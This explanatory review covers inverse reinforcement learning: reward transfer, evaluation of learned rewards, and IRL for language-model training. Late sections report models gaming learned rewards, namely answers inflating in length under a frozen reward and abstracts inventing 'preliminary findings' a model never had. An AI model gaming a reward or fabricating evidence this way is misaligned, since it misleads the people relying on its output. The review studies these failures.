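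The researchers tested this in a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the wind strength and recorded between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, as measured by θ₂. The learned reward then worked better in a south wind and in a windless grid where each action had a new effect.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

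A designer who can alter the environment can look for informative differences deliberately. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can change an object's weight or the friction of a table much more cheaply than it can pay for another hour of an operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for choosing among a fixed list of environments:

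1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is reasonably reliable.
2. For each environment on the list, calculate how sensitive the expert's behaviour there would be to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where that sensitivity is greatest, update the reward, and return to step 2.

In the driver example, the learner would request no more demonstrations from July mornings once it was clear how much a minute matters to the driver. Earlier active-query methods, such as the one from Bajgar and colleagues, chose the starting state within a single environment. Here the learner chooses the transition law, so it can distinguish rewards that no starting state in the original environment would distinguish.

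The method bounds the worst loss across the listed environments. After the warm-up in step 1, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this bound, however long the list is. Simply rotating through the list can waste most of the demonstrations if it contains one informative environment and many redundant ones. For environments not on the list, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the listed environments can reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

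The researchers first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had ten training environments and 100 demonstrations, and the researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of training environments differed by similar amounts. In the "unevenly different" sets, some were near-duplicates and others had little in common with the rest. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs:

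| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL, environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The most awkward result for IRL is in the last two rows, where a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions (cloning), although transfer is supposed to be the main advantage of learning a reward. The comparison favoured IRL, which trained a new policy for each test environment using that environment's transition law, while cloning used the same policy everywhere. IRL probably did worse because the new policies were optimised for arbitrary shaping terms left over from the original environment.

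This is consistent with the robot-arm experiment by Szot and colleagues, in which learned rewards transferred better than copied actions to moderately distant targets, because there the targets moved but the transition law stayed the same. The random environments were also an especially hard test, because the reward had a separate weight for every state-action pair. Better features would have ruled out many of the false rewards.

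Using several environments does not guarantee a large improvement either. In the set whose environments differed unevenly, rotating through all ten reduced the loss only to 19.6, compared with 20.0 for cloning from a single environment. In the set whose environments differed evenly, rotation did almost as well as active choice. Active choice is most useful when many of the available environments are nearly the same, which is probably common when a designer makes small changes to one simulator.

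The researchers also tested the method on 100 mazes of 49 squares each. The expert earned a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Only this slower version has the guarantee. Since nobody can calculate the required length of the warm-up in practice, the researchers set it to a third of the demonstrations.

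The learner often picked unsolvable mazes. In an open maze where walls block every goal, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows she has no preference among the ordinary squares. When she walks straight to a goal in another maze, the learner can then attribute her choice to the goal rather than to the squares along the way.

This would probably not work as well with people. The simulated experts followed the maximum-entropy model exactly, and the learner knew how much randomness to expect. A person in a maze with no reachable goal might give up, search for a hidden door or follow the left-hand wall out of habit, and the learner could mistake any of these for a preference. The theory allows for experts who depart from the model, but this introduces an additional error.

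The method also needs known features, a reward that is a weighted sum of them, and environments small enough to solve exactly. It has to find a good policy in every environment it uses, so it needs several well-understood environments instead of one exact copy. The researchers leave neural network rewards and larger tasks to future work.

### When only one source is available

A hospital may have expert records from one setting and want a policy for another, but it cannot change how patients' bodies respond to a drug to learn more about what doctors value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert can still work approximately if the new transition law is close enough to the old one. For larger changes, someone has to choose among the rewards that fit the records.

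Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make that choice with an *anchor*, an assumption that fixes the average reward of a chosen policy in every state:

Σ μ(a|s) · r(s,a) = g(s), summed over the actions a

Here μ is the chosen policy and g is the value the designer assigns to each state. In the simplest case, μ always takes one particular action. For example, a designer might say that withholding treatment has a reward of zero in every state. This constraint removes the ambiguity because it leaves only one possible function v in the formula from Cao and colleagues.

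We cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the anchor is right. If doctors consider it much worse to leave a patient in shock untreated than to leave a recovering patient untreated, an anchor that sets both rewards to zero is wrong. In the original hospital, this error is only a shaping term and does not change the best treatment, but it can change the best treatment in a hospital where patients respond differently. Hao and colleagues assume the anchor is correct and study the remaining errors.

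The obvious way to reuse a learned reward is to estimate it from the old environment and then plan with it in the new one. Any error in fitting the old data then carries directly into the new plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of that fitting error, although errors in the estimated transition laws remain.

They compared the two procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the original environment and 25,000 episodes from a version in which patients responded differently. In the setting with the least random treatment choices, the joint method cut the average squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7. But the loss from using the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, or about 2%. In two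 settings with more random choices, the loss fell by about 4% and 1%. The policies improved little because the better value estimates seldom changed which treatment looked best.

The joint method also needs data from the new environment before it can produce a policy. This data does not have to come from experts, but the test used ten times as many of these records as expert records. The guarantee requires the expert's data to cover the situations that the best policy will meet in the new environment. Records from a ward that never admits children would not meet that requirement for a children's hospital.

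## Reproducing environments to evaluate a learned reward

Researchers also need an environment to test a learned reward. They need an exact copy of the original environment to repeat a published result, but a different one to check whether the reward captures the expert's goal, because many incorrect rewards produce the right behaviour in a single environment.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user likes state A best, B second and C least, but the learned reward ranks C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and anyone who repeats the experiment will confirm that the learned reward works. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C instead of B. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures of a learned reward from weak to strong. The weakest checks only whether the best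 action under the learned reward is also best under the true one, so it would miss this error.

A learned reward can be faulty even if the policy trained with it succeeds repeatedly in the same environment. Gleave and colleagues tested AIRL, which trains a policy and a reward together, in a maze where a point has to steer around a wall. The policies trained alongside its two rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. When they trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards in the same maze, the scores fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were probably reasonable only in the places the original policies visited.

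A bad score after retraining may also mean that the training itself failed. In the point task from Szot and colleagues, AIRL's reward produced a good policy after three times as many training steps.

### Details that change a result

The maze scores conflict with earlier results from Fu and colleagues, who introduced AIRL and this maze and found that rewards based only on the state worked well for new policies. Differences in implementation may explain the disagreement, since small ones can have large effects.

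The simulator's version is one such difference. An update that changes how feet grip the floor changes the transition law, so a policy that kept a simulated robot upright in the old version may let it fall in the new one. Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, puts a version number in each task's name (HalfCheetah-v2, for example) so that researchers can say which version they used.

Results also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the network's starting weights. Suppose a method fails in one run out of five. Three runs will all succeed with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so a paper that uses three seeds has about an even chance of missing the problem. With ten seeds, the chance falls to 11%.

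Papers may also leave out dozens of settings. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, studied such settings for AIRL and similar classifier-based methods. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrator. In the first round they drew 57 settings at random for each of more than 120,000 agents. They then removed the clearly bad options and trained another 250,000 agents with 43 settings.

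Rescaling the inputs to the neural networks often affected results more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm. It greatly improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. When a paper introduces a new algorithm and also changes the scaling, it is therefore easy to attribute the results to the wrong change.

Orsini and colleagues scored every agent by the task's true reward. Someone who has only demonstrations cannot choose settings that way, so the study's best results are probably better than most users would get. The study also tested each policy only in the environment where it was trained. Two components of AIRL brought no benefit there, but Fu and colleagues had added them to make rewards transferable, and the study did not test transfer.

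Sometimes nobody outside can repeat the experiment at all. Google, for example, withholds the trips behind its route-planning rewards to protect users' privacy.

### Episode endings that give the task away

The rule for ending an episode can tell a learner what to do before it learns anything from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced this problem to the reward formula in the imitation method GAIL:

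reward = −ln(1 − D)

D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative, and the agent gets no reward after the episode ends, so each extra step either raises its total reward or leaves it unchanged.

Their example has three states, which could be a commuter's home, a junction and her office. The expert drives from home to the junction and then to the office, where the episode ends. The learner drives to the junction, returns home, drives to the junction again and only then goes to the office. A perfectly trained classifier gives these values:

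- Home to junction makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so D = 1/2 and the reward is 0.69.
- Junction to office makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.
- Junction to home never appears in the expert's record, so D = 0 and the reward is 0.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

expert: 0.69 + 1.09 = 1.78

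learner: 0.69 + 0 + 0.68 + 1.07 = 2.44

The detour earns more reward than the expert's route. If the classifier stopped learning here, an agent that drove back and forth forever would earn about 35 and never reach the office. The direct route earns more only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which is far lower than usual.

The bias ruins the policy in the commuter's case, but on other tasks it makes a learner look skilled. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always output 0.5, so the robot earned 0.69 for every step it stayed up. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything from the expert.

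The formula ln D is always negative, so it has the opposite bias, towards ending the episode early. AIRL's formula can take either sign, but early in training the learner's behaviour can easily be told apart from the expert's by the classifier, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end the episode early.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by adding a final state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The classifier learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If the expert's episodes end at the office, being in the final state counts as expert-like behaviour and also earns a reward. They tested the fix with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations. The arm completely failed to learn the tasks with GAIL's formula and no final state, but learned them quickly with the fix.

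Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect. In five of their ten tasks, better behaviour makes episodes longer. On those tasks, GAIL's formula did much better than the others when the final state was left out, but the advantage disappeared when it was included. A simpler precaution is to give every episode the same length, so that its ending provides no information.

### Machine-made and human demonstrations

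Researchers usually test imitation methods on demonstrations from another program, which are easy to regenerate. Orsini and colleagues checked whether conclusions from such data also hold for human demonstrations. They used two simulated tasks for a five-fingered robot hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, for which they had recordings of both a trained program and a human operator. Each learner received 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept to make the task harder.

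The best design depended on whether the demonstrations came from a program or from people. AIRL's reward formula worked best with the program's demonstrations and GAIL's with the human ones. Showing the classifier the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with the program's data and hurt with human data. Human demonstrations also needed smaller classifiers, lower learning rates and stronger protection against overfitting. A researcher who chose a method using a program's demonstrations could therefore pick the wrong one for human demonstrations.

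People differ from programs in several ways that could cause this. An operator may pause to think, so that doing nothing becomes the most common action in a state where it achieves nothing. The operators also decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200, so the learner may have been unable to match them. In theory, AIRL's formula sets no upper limit on the penalty for doing something the expert never does, whereas the measure behind GAIL's formula is bounded. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this makes GAIL's formula more forgiving when an exact match is impossible.

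Some of the difference may come from the mismatch in time limits rather than from human behaviour. Two tasks are also too few to establish a general rule, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust rankings based only on simulated experts, and much of the evidence on IRL is of this kind.

### One change at a time

To find out what a learner has understood, a researcher has to change the environment. Early IRL researchers modified whatever environments were available. Fu and colleagues, for example, disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Such tasks often have a goal as simple as running forward, so they reveal little about whether a learner can work out a more complicated intention.

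*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) provides a more systematic test. A robot with a gripper moves coloured blocks around a flat workspace in eight tasks, such as arranging blocks in a line or sorting them by colour. People give all the demonstrations from one fixed starting arrangement. The tests then change one aspect at a time. They shift positions slightly, use a completely new layout, or vary the colours, the shapes, the number of blocks, or the friction and motor strength. A final test combines all the changes that apply to the task.

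Separate tests make failures easier to diagnose. If a robot can push a red square but not a yellow one, it has mistaken the colour for part of the goal. The table gives average scores over all eight tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for doing nothing. Each learner had ten demonstrations per task.

| Method | Original arrangement | Small shifts | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
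| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural cloning, trained on all tasks | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL, trained on all tasks | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

GAIL beat behavioural cloning in the original arrangement, but both almost completely failed when the objects were in new positions. In one task the robot drove through much the same forward arc wherever it started. Training on all eight tasks together did not help overall, perhaps because the policies used colour to tell the tasks apart. Adding small rotations, shifts and noise to the training images improved scores, but not nearly enough to cope with a new layout. Toyer and colleagues point out that 14-month-old infants can copy what someone does with an object even when its colour, its shape or the room changes.

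These results are for copied behaviour, though, so they do not show how well a learned reward would do. Neither method in the table trains a new policy on a reward in the changed environment, as IRL can. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, which infers a reward, but could not get it to work well on most tasks.

*TW-CRL* (2025) ran a narrower test of this kind on methods that learn a reward. In a maze with traps, all the demonstrations had the goal in a single cell. The learners then trained and were scored in three settings, with the goal in one cell, in one of three cells, or anywhere. The paper's new method scored 253, 240 and 221 in these settings, while GAIL scored 159, 60 and 55. Only the goal's position changed, so the test does not cover new physics or new kinds of object.

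### Comparing rewards without training a policy

If the researcher knows the true reward, there is a way to evaluate a learned one that avoids retraining. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC that compares the two functions directly, in two steps. The first removes potential shaping, the harmless bonus for moving between states, by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

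The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and calculates

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

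Gleave and colleagues calculated this distance for several rewards in the maze. They then trained new policies on each reward in a second maze with the wall in a different place:

| Reward | Distance, sampled from random actions | Distance, sampled from random and expert actions | Score in the second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −6.3 |
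| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

Except in one case, a small distance went with a good score, even in a maze that played no part in calculating it. (The two best learned rewards had an advantage over AIRL, because a program that knew the true reward supplied the values and comparisons.)

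The exception is Mirage, which the researchers designed to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward except at a spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random actions rarely lead there, so the distance looks tiny, and only the mixed sample reveals the difference. A distance therefore depends on coverage as much as learning does. For example, a distance calculated from July traffic would be zero for two rewards that treat ice in completely different ways.

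Gleave and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on the learned reward loses at most

16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K measures how much more often the policies make any given transition than it appears in the sample. For a sample spread evenly over 100 states and four actions, K can be as high as 40,000. At γ = 0.99, the distance would then have to be below about 1 in 6 million to guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of 100. EPIC is useful because it predicted scores well in experiments, and the guarantee adds little.

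Later measures take the transition law into account. DARD (2022) averages over transitions that are closer to physically possible ones. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. Suppose policy 2 scores higher than policy 1 under the learned reward. As a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, the true reward lost by switching from policy 1 to policy 2 is at most a constant times the distance. The largest such loss also has a lower limit, so a large distance means that some such switch would lose a lot of true reward.

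Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. In a larger task with continuous movement, they could estimate the distance only by sampling. The estimate for a harmlessly reshaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although its real distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the right order, but they can't be treated as absolute errors.

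A STARC distance applies to one transition law, so a reward that is close to the true reward on a test track may be far from it in the city. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* adds that the distances between almost all pairs of rewards lie near the middle of the scale, so a learned reward at a middling distance from the true one is no closer than a random guess would be.

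Most real data sets also cover far fewer transitions than these measures assume. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages also include the impossible moves, whose rewards may be undefined. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, adjust the averages to cope with such gaps. They note that STARC's best versions require estimates of long-term value, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. With their measure, rewards inferred from the same agent looked more alike, and rewards from different agents less alike, than with earlier measures.

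Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting the largest group of rewards that agree. This can catch an error that only one method makes. But if every method learned from drives recorded in July, they could all assign no penalty to ice.

### Two test environments that settle the question

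Checking whether an agent already has the right reward can be easier than learning that reward. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proves that two specially built environments are enough for this check, no matter how many others the agent will later face.

The tester first rescales the true reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every state of both environments, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose the worst state is a ditch, the best is home, and a slow but safe road is worth 0.6. An agent with the right reward should gamble on leaving the road only if α is above 0.6.

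1. In the first environment, the tester sets α slightly below each state's true value, say 0.595 for the slow road. The agent should stay.
2. In the second, the tester sets α slightly above it, say 0.605. The agent should gamble.

To choose correctly in every state, an agent must value the slow road between 0.595 and 0.605, and every other state just as accurately. Brown and colleagues prove that if no value is off by more than ε(1 − γ)/2, the agent loses at most ε in any environment with the same states and true reward. At γ = 0.99, if no value is off by more than 0.005, the agent loses at most 1 out of a possible 100.

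The proof needs several strong assumptions:

- The tester knows the true reward, and it depends only on the state.
- The agent always takes the best action for some fixed reward, including during the test.
- The tester can give the environments any transition law, including one in which a slow road leads straight home 59.5% of the time.
- The tester can see the agent's choice in every state, so for a million states the "two queries" involve two million choices.

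The second assumption rules out the noisy policies of maximum-entropy IRL. A tester who can only watch a policy act, and cannot assume that it is rational, cannot prove from any finite number of observations that the policy is exactly right, because a policy that acts at random might happen to choose well every time.

Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that misjudged the slow road by 0.007, and nothing else, would fail even though it could never lose more than 0.7.

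Brown and colleagues also tried a more practical test in a driving simulator, where the agent had to choose one trajectory from each pair. When a program with a known reward supplied the right answers, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of these tests had only six questions. A pilot study with answers from people reached 72% accuracy.

### Judging a policy from old records

A hospital cannot build trial environments for its patients, so researchers have to judge a new treatment policy from records of the old one. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The standard method gives each patient a weight and averages the weighted results:

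estimated value = average of (W × total reward), where W = the product over all decisions of P(action under the new policy) / P(action under the old policy)

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 80 of 100 similar patients and drug B to 20, and the new policy always gives B. The 80 patients on A get a weight of zero. Each patient on B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the 20 patients represent all 100. If 12 of the 20 recovered, the estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 12 × 5 / 100, or 60%.

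If the doctors choose between the treatments again the next day with the same probabilities, only about 4 of the 100 patients will have received B on both days, and each counts 25 times. After three days the expected number is 0.8 and each counts 125 times, so the estimate depends on whether one patient recovered.

Real treatments involve many more decisions. The hypotension policy from Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez selected a treatment every half hour, and its choices matched the doctors' 64% of the time. If matches were independent from one step to the next, about 190 of the study's 16,502 patients would have received exactly the policy's treatment for five hours, and about two for ten hours. In practice, matches probably cluster in stable patients, so more records would follow the policy throughout, but mostly from the easy cases.

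Policies that stay close to the doctors' habits are therefore the easiest to evaluate but the least likely to improve on those habits. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Weighting can't be used to evaluate a treatment that nobody gave. An unrecorded allergy would also distort the weights, as it does a learned reward.

Off-policy evaluation is also an awkward way to check IRL because, as Brown and colleagues point out, it typically requires an explicit reward. Scoring the new policy by the learned reward would assume that reward is correct, which is what the evaluation is supposed to test. Researchers can score the policy by patient survival instead, but survival is only one of the things doctors care about.

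## How the limits apply to language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. When the model only has to write one answer, a developer can copy its environment perfectly, whereas a hospital cannot copy its patients to test a treatment policy. Good demonstrations and expert knowledge are still scarce, and the environment becomes hard to copy once the model talks with people or operates software.

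### Writing as a series of decisions

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, fit text generation into the usual framework:

- The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt.
- The action is the next token.
- The transition law appends that token. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is".
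- The episode ends when the model picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit.
- The reward is missing, and someone has to supply it or learn it from data.

Nothing in this transition law is random, so the exponential formula of maximum-entropy IRL is exact. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a starting model. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give the best policy under that penalty:

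P(answer | prompt) = P₀(answer | prompt) × exp(r / β) / Z

Solving for the reward r for the whole answer gives r = β ln(P / P₀) + β ln Z, where P₀ is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Since Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, even unlimited demonstrations show only the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt. This limit does no harm here, because the model cannot choose its prompts.

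The inner loop still needs a lot of computation but no simulator. Coverage is a much bigger problem, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a typical dataset has one expert answer per prompt.

### Learning a reward from written answers

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text of every kind. Developers then usually train it on good answers to prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This is behavioural cloning, and it has the same weakness as in driving, because one odd sentence changes the text that the model continues from. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason IRL should generalise better.

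But the distinction between copying and IRL is less sharp for text than for robots. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of an IRL method, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. They extracted this reward and used it for further training, which improved how well the model followed instructions.

Most IRL methods for language models learn a separate reward, in much the same way as GAIL and AIRL:

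1. The model writes its own answers to the prompts that the expert answered.
2. A classifier learns to estimate D, the probability that an answer came from the expert.
3. The model trains by reinforcement learning on a reward based on D, such as ln D − ln(1 − D).
4. The classifier trains again on the model's new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The more common way to learn a reward is from comparisons. A person reads two answers and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict the choice with the same formula as T-REX. Sun and van der Schaar also count this as IRL, in a broad sense. They explain that asking users to write ideal answers is too expensive at scale. But comparisons can be noisy and costly to label, and showing users' data to annotators raises privacy concerns.

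When people compare two answers, they show directly which one they prefer, even if both are flawed. An expert's written answer comes with no rejected alternative, so the learner uses its own answers as the rejected ones, on the assumption that the expert's are better. The learner can then treat anything that sets the expert's answers apart, such as their length or a favourite phrase, as part of the goal.

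In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that quadrupling the number of written answers halves the bound on the error from a limited sample. The proof covers only prompts from the same source as the training data. In tests with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, their method compared favourably with supervised fine-tuning.

### Experiments with answers alone

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their critic compares the expert's answer with the model's and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 models and a separate judge that scores one answer at a time. In both methods, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, but the training data contains only final answers.

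The table compares these methods with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, and with reinforcement learning from an automatic checker that marks each answer right or wrong. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for poetry, where they show how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the expert's.

| Task | Source | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
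| Make 24 from four numbers (1.5 billion parameters) | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics (7 billion) | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry (7 billion) | Cai and colleagues | 5.9 | 25.0 | none |
| Multiply four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Reach a target number by editing code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Work out a molecule's formula | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

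Learned rewards clearly beat fine-tuning in five of the six tasks, but part of this advantage probably comes from letting the model reason before it answers. A model trained to give the answer to a multiplication without any working is unlikely to get it right. When Cai and colleagues had the model write explanations for the expert's answers and then fine-tuned it on both, its score in general mathematics rose from 42.3% to 48.6%, still well below the 57.5% achieved with learned rewards.

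Two of the wins over the checker need a caveat, because Bou and colleagues trained their method for longer than the checker-based models. Their method also needed a large judge. On the coding task, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 71.8%, while one with 32 billion reached 87.8%.

In these mathematical tasks, the expert's only goal is to be right. In a more revealing test, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote abstracts for US medical research proposals from their titles. Evaluators who held or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field compared a real abstract with a generated one, and mistook the real abstract for the generated one 55% of the time. Before training, the model's rate was 44%, and the rate for three leading commercial models was 21–37%.

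The imitation is impressive, but the judge could learn only what a real abstract looks like. The later abstracts based their hypotheses on "preliminary findings", although the model had received only a title. A scientist reports preliminary findings because she has some, but the text doesn't show whether they exist, so a reward learned from it can favour invented findings.

### Prompts and tasks outside the training data

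Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested their method on prompts from outside the training data. They call it distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, but it uses the same cycle of classifier and policy. The expert was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from a public chat collection. GPT-4o scored the small model's answers to held-out prompts from that collection and to three other sets of instructions.

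A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 on the familiar collection before training, 49.2 after fine-tuning and 50.8 with the learned reward. Its average scores on the three unfamiliar sets were 48.3, 48.3 and 50.0. Fine-tuning therefore did not raise the average on unfamiliar prompts, while the learned reward raised it by 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 points on the familiar collection.

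The gain is small, and the scoring scale is crude, since the small model also outscored GPT-5-Chat on two of the three unfamiliar sets. The new prompts were still ordinary requests to a chatbot, so they are more like a rearranged table for a robot than a hazard that appears in none of the recordings.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested whether a learned reward, rather than a finished policy, carries over. They learned rewards from worked solutions to school arithmetic, science questions and medical questions, then used each reward to pick the best of 16 answers from another model. All 18 combinations of reward and task beat a random pick, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points.

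Rewards learned from medical reasoning improved arithmetic by 12 to 13 points, as much as rewards learned from arithmetic did. They may have captured general signs of sound reasoning, or only signs that an answer has gone wrong. The method also had an advantage close to having a checker, because it counted a model's reasoning as good whenever the final answer matched the expert's. When used for training, the learned rewards beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, counting the best of three settings in each.

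### Rewards that fade or get exploited

A reward that comes from a classifier has a further weakness. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that it depends on which model's answers the classifier trained against. For a perfect classifier,

ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln(expert's probability of the answer / model's probability of the answer)

Suppose an expert cites a source in 60% of answers, the model does so in 20%, and the classifier uses only this feature to tell them apart. The reward is then ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1, for citing a source and ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.7, for not citing one. Once the model also cites sources in 60% of answers, both rewards are zero. The expert still values sources, but the final reward doesn't reflect this, so a new model trained on it would learn nothing about citing them.

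Freezing the reward early avoids this, but then the model can exploit its errors. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, measured the damage with a reward that people can inspect. It uses eight features of an answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic measures and length. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children. Another AI model then compared the results with the original model's answers:

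| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Learned reward only, updated during training | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then an updated reward | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then a frozen reward | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then a frozen reward without length | 83.7% |

The frozen reward generally rose with length because longer answers had looked more like the expert's. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert's averaged 532. Ye and colleagues saw the same failure with a frozen reward after about 300 training steps. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiment, removing length from the features fixed most of the problem without any updates.

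### The proposal for interactionless IRL

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose learning the reward without running a policy. They argue that current methods tie the reward so closely to one model that developers cannot reuse it for the next model or correct it without retraining. Developers could inspect and edit a separate reward, and different organisations could share it, for example hospitals that want the same standard of medical advice.

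Their method first trains a model to measure how closely a state resembles the expert data. An adjustable function g then turns this similarity E(s) into a reward. Leaving out a weight that can change over time, training maximises

average of g(E(s)) over expert data − average of g(E(s)) over bad examples, if there are any

Automated testers then search the reward for mistakes, people review the most important ones, and each correction must pass new tests. For language models, Malomgré and Simoens suggest measuring similarity on features that another program extracts from text. The reward could filter out bad lines of reasoning while the model writes, without changing the model.

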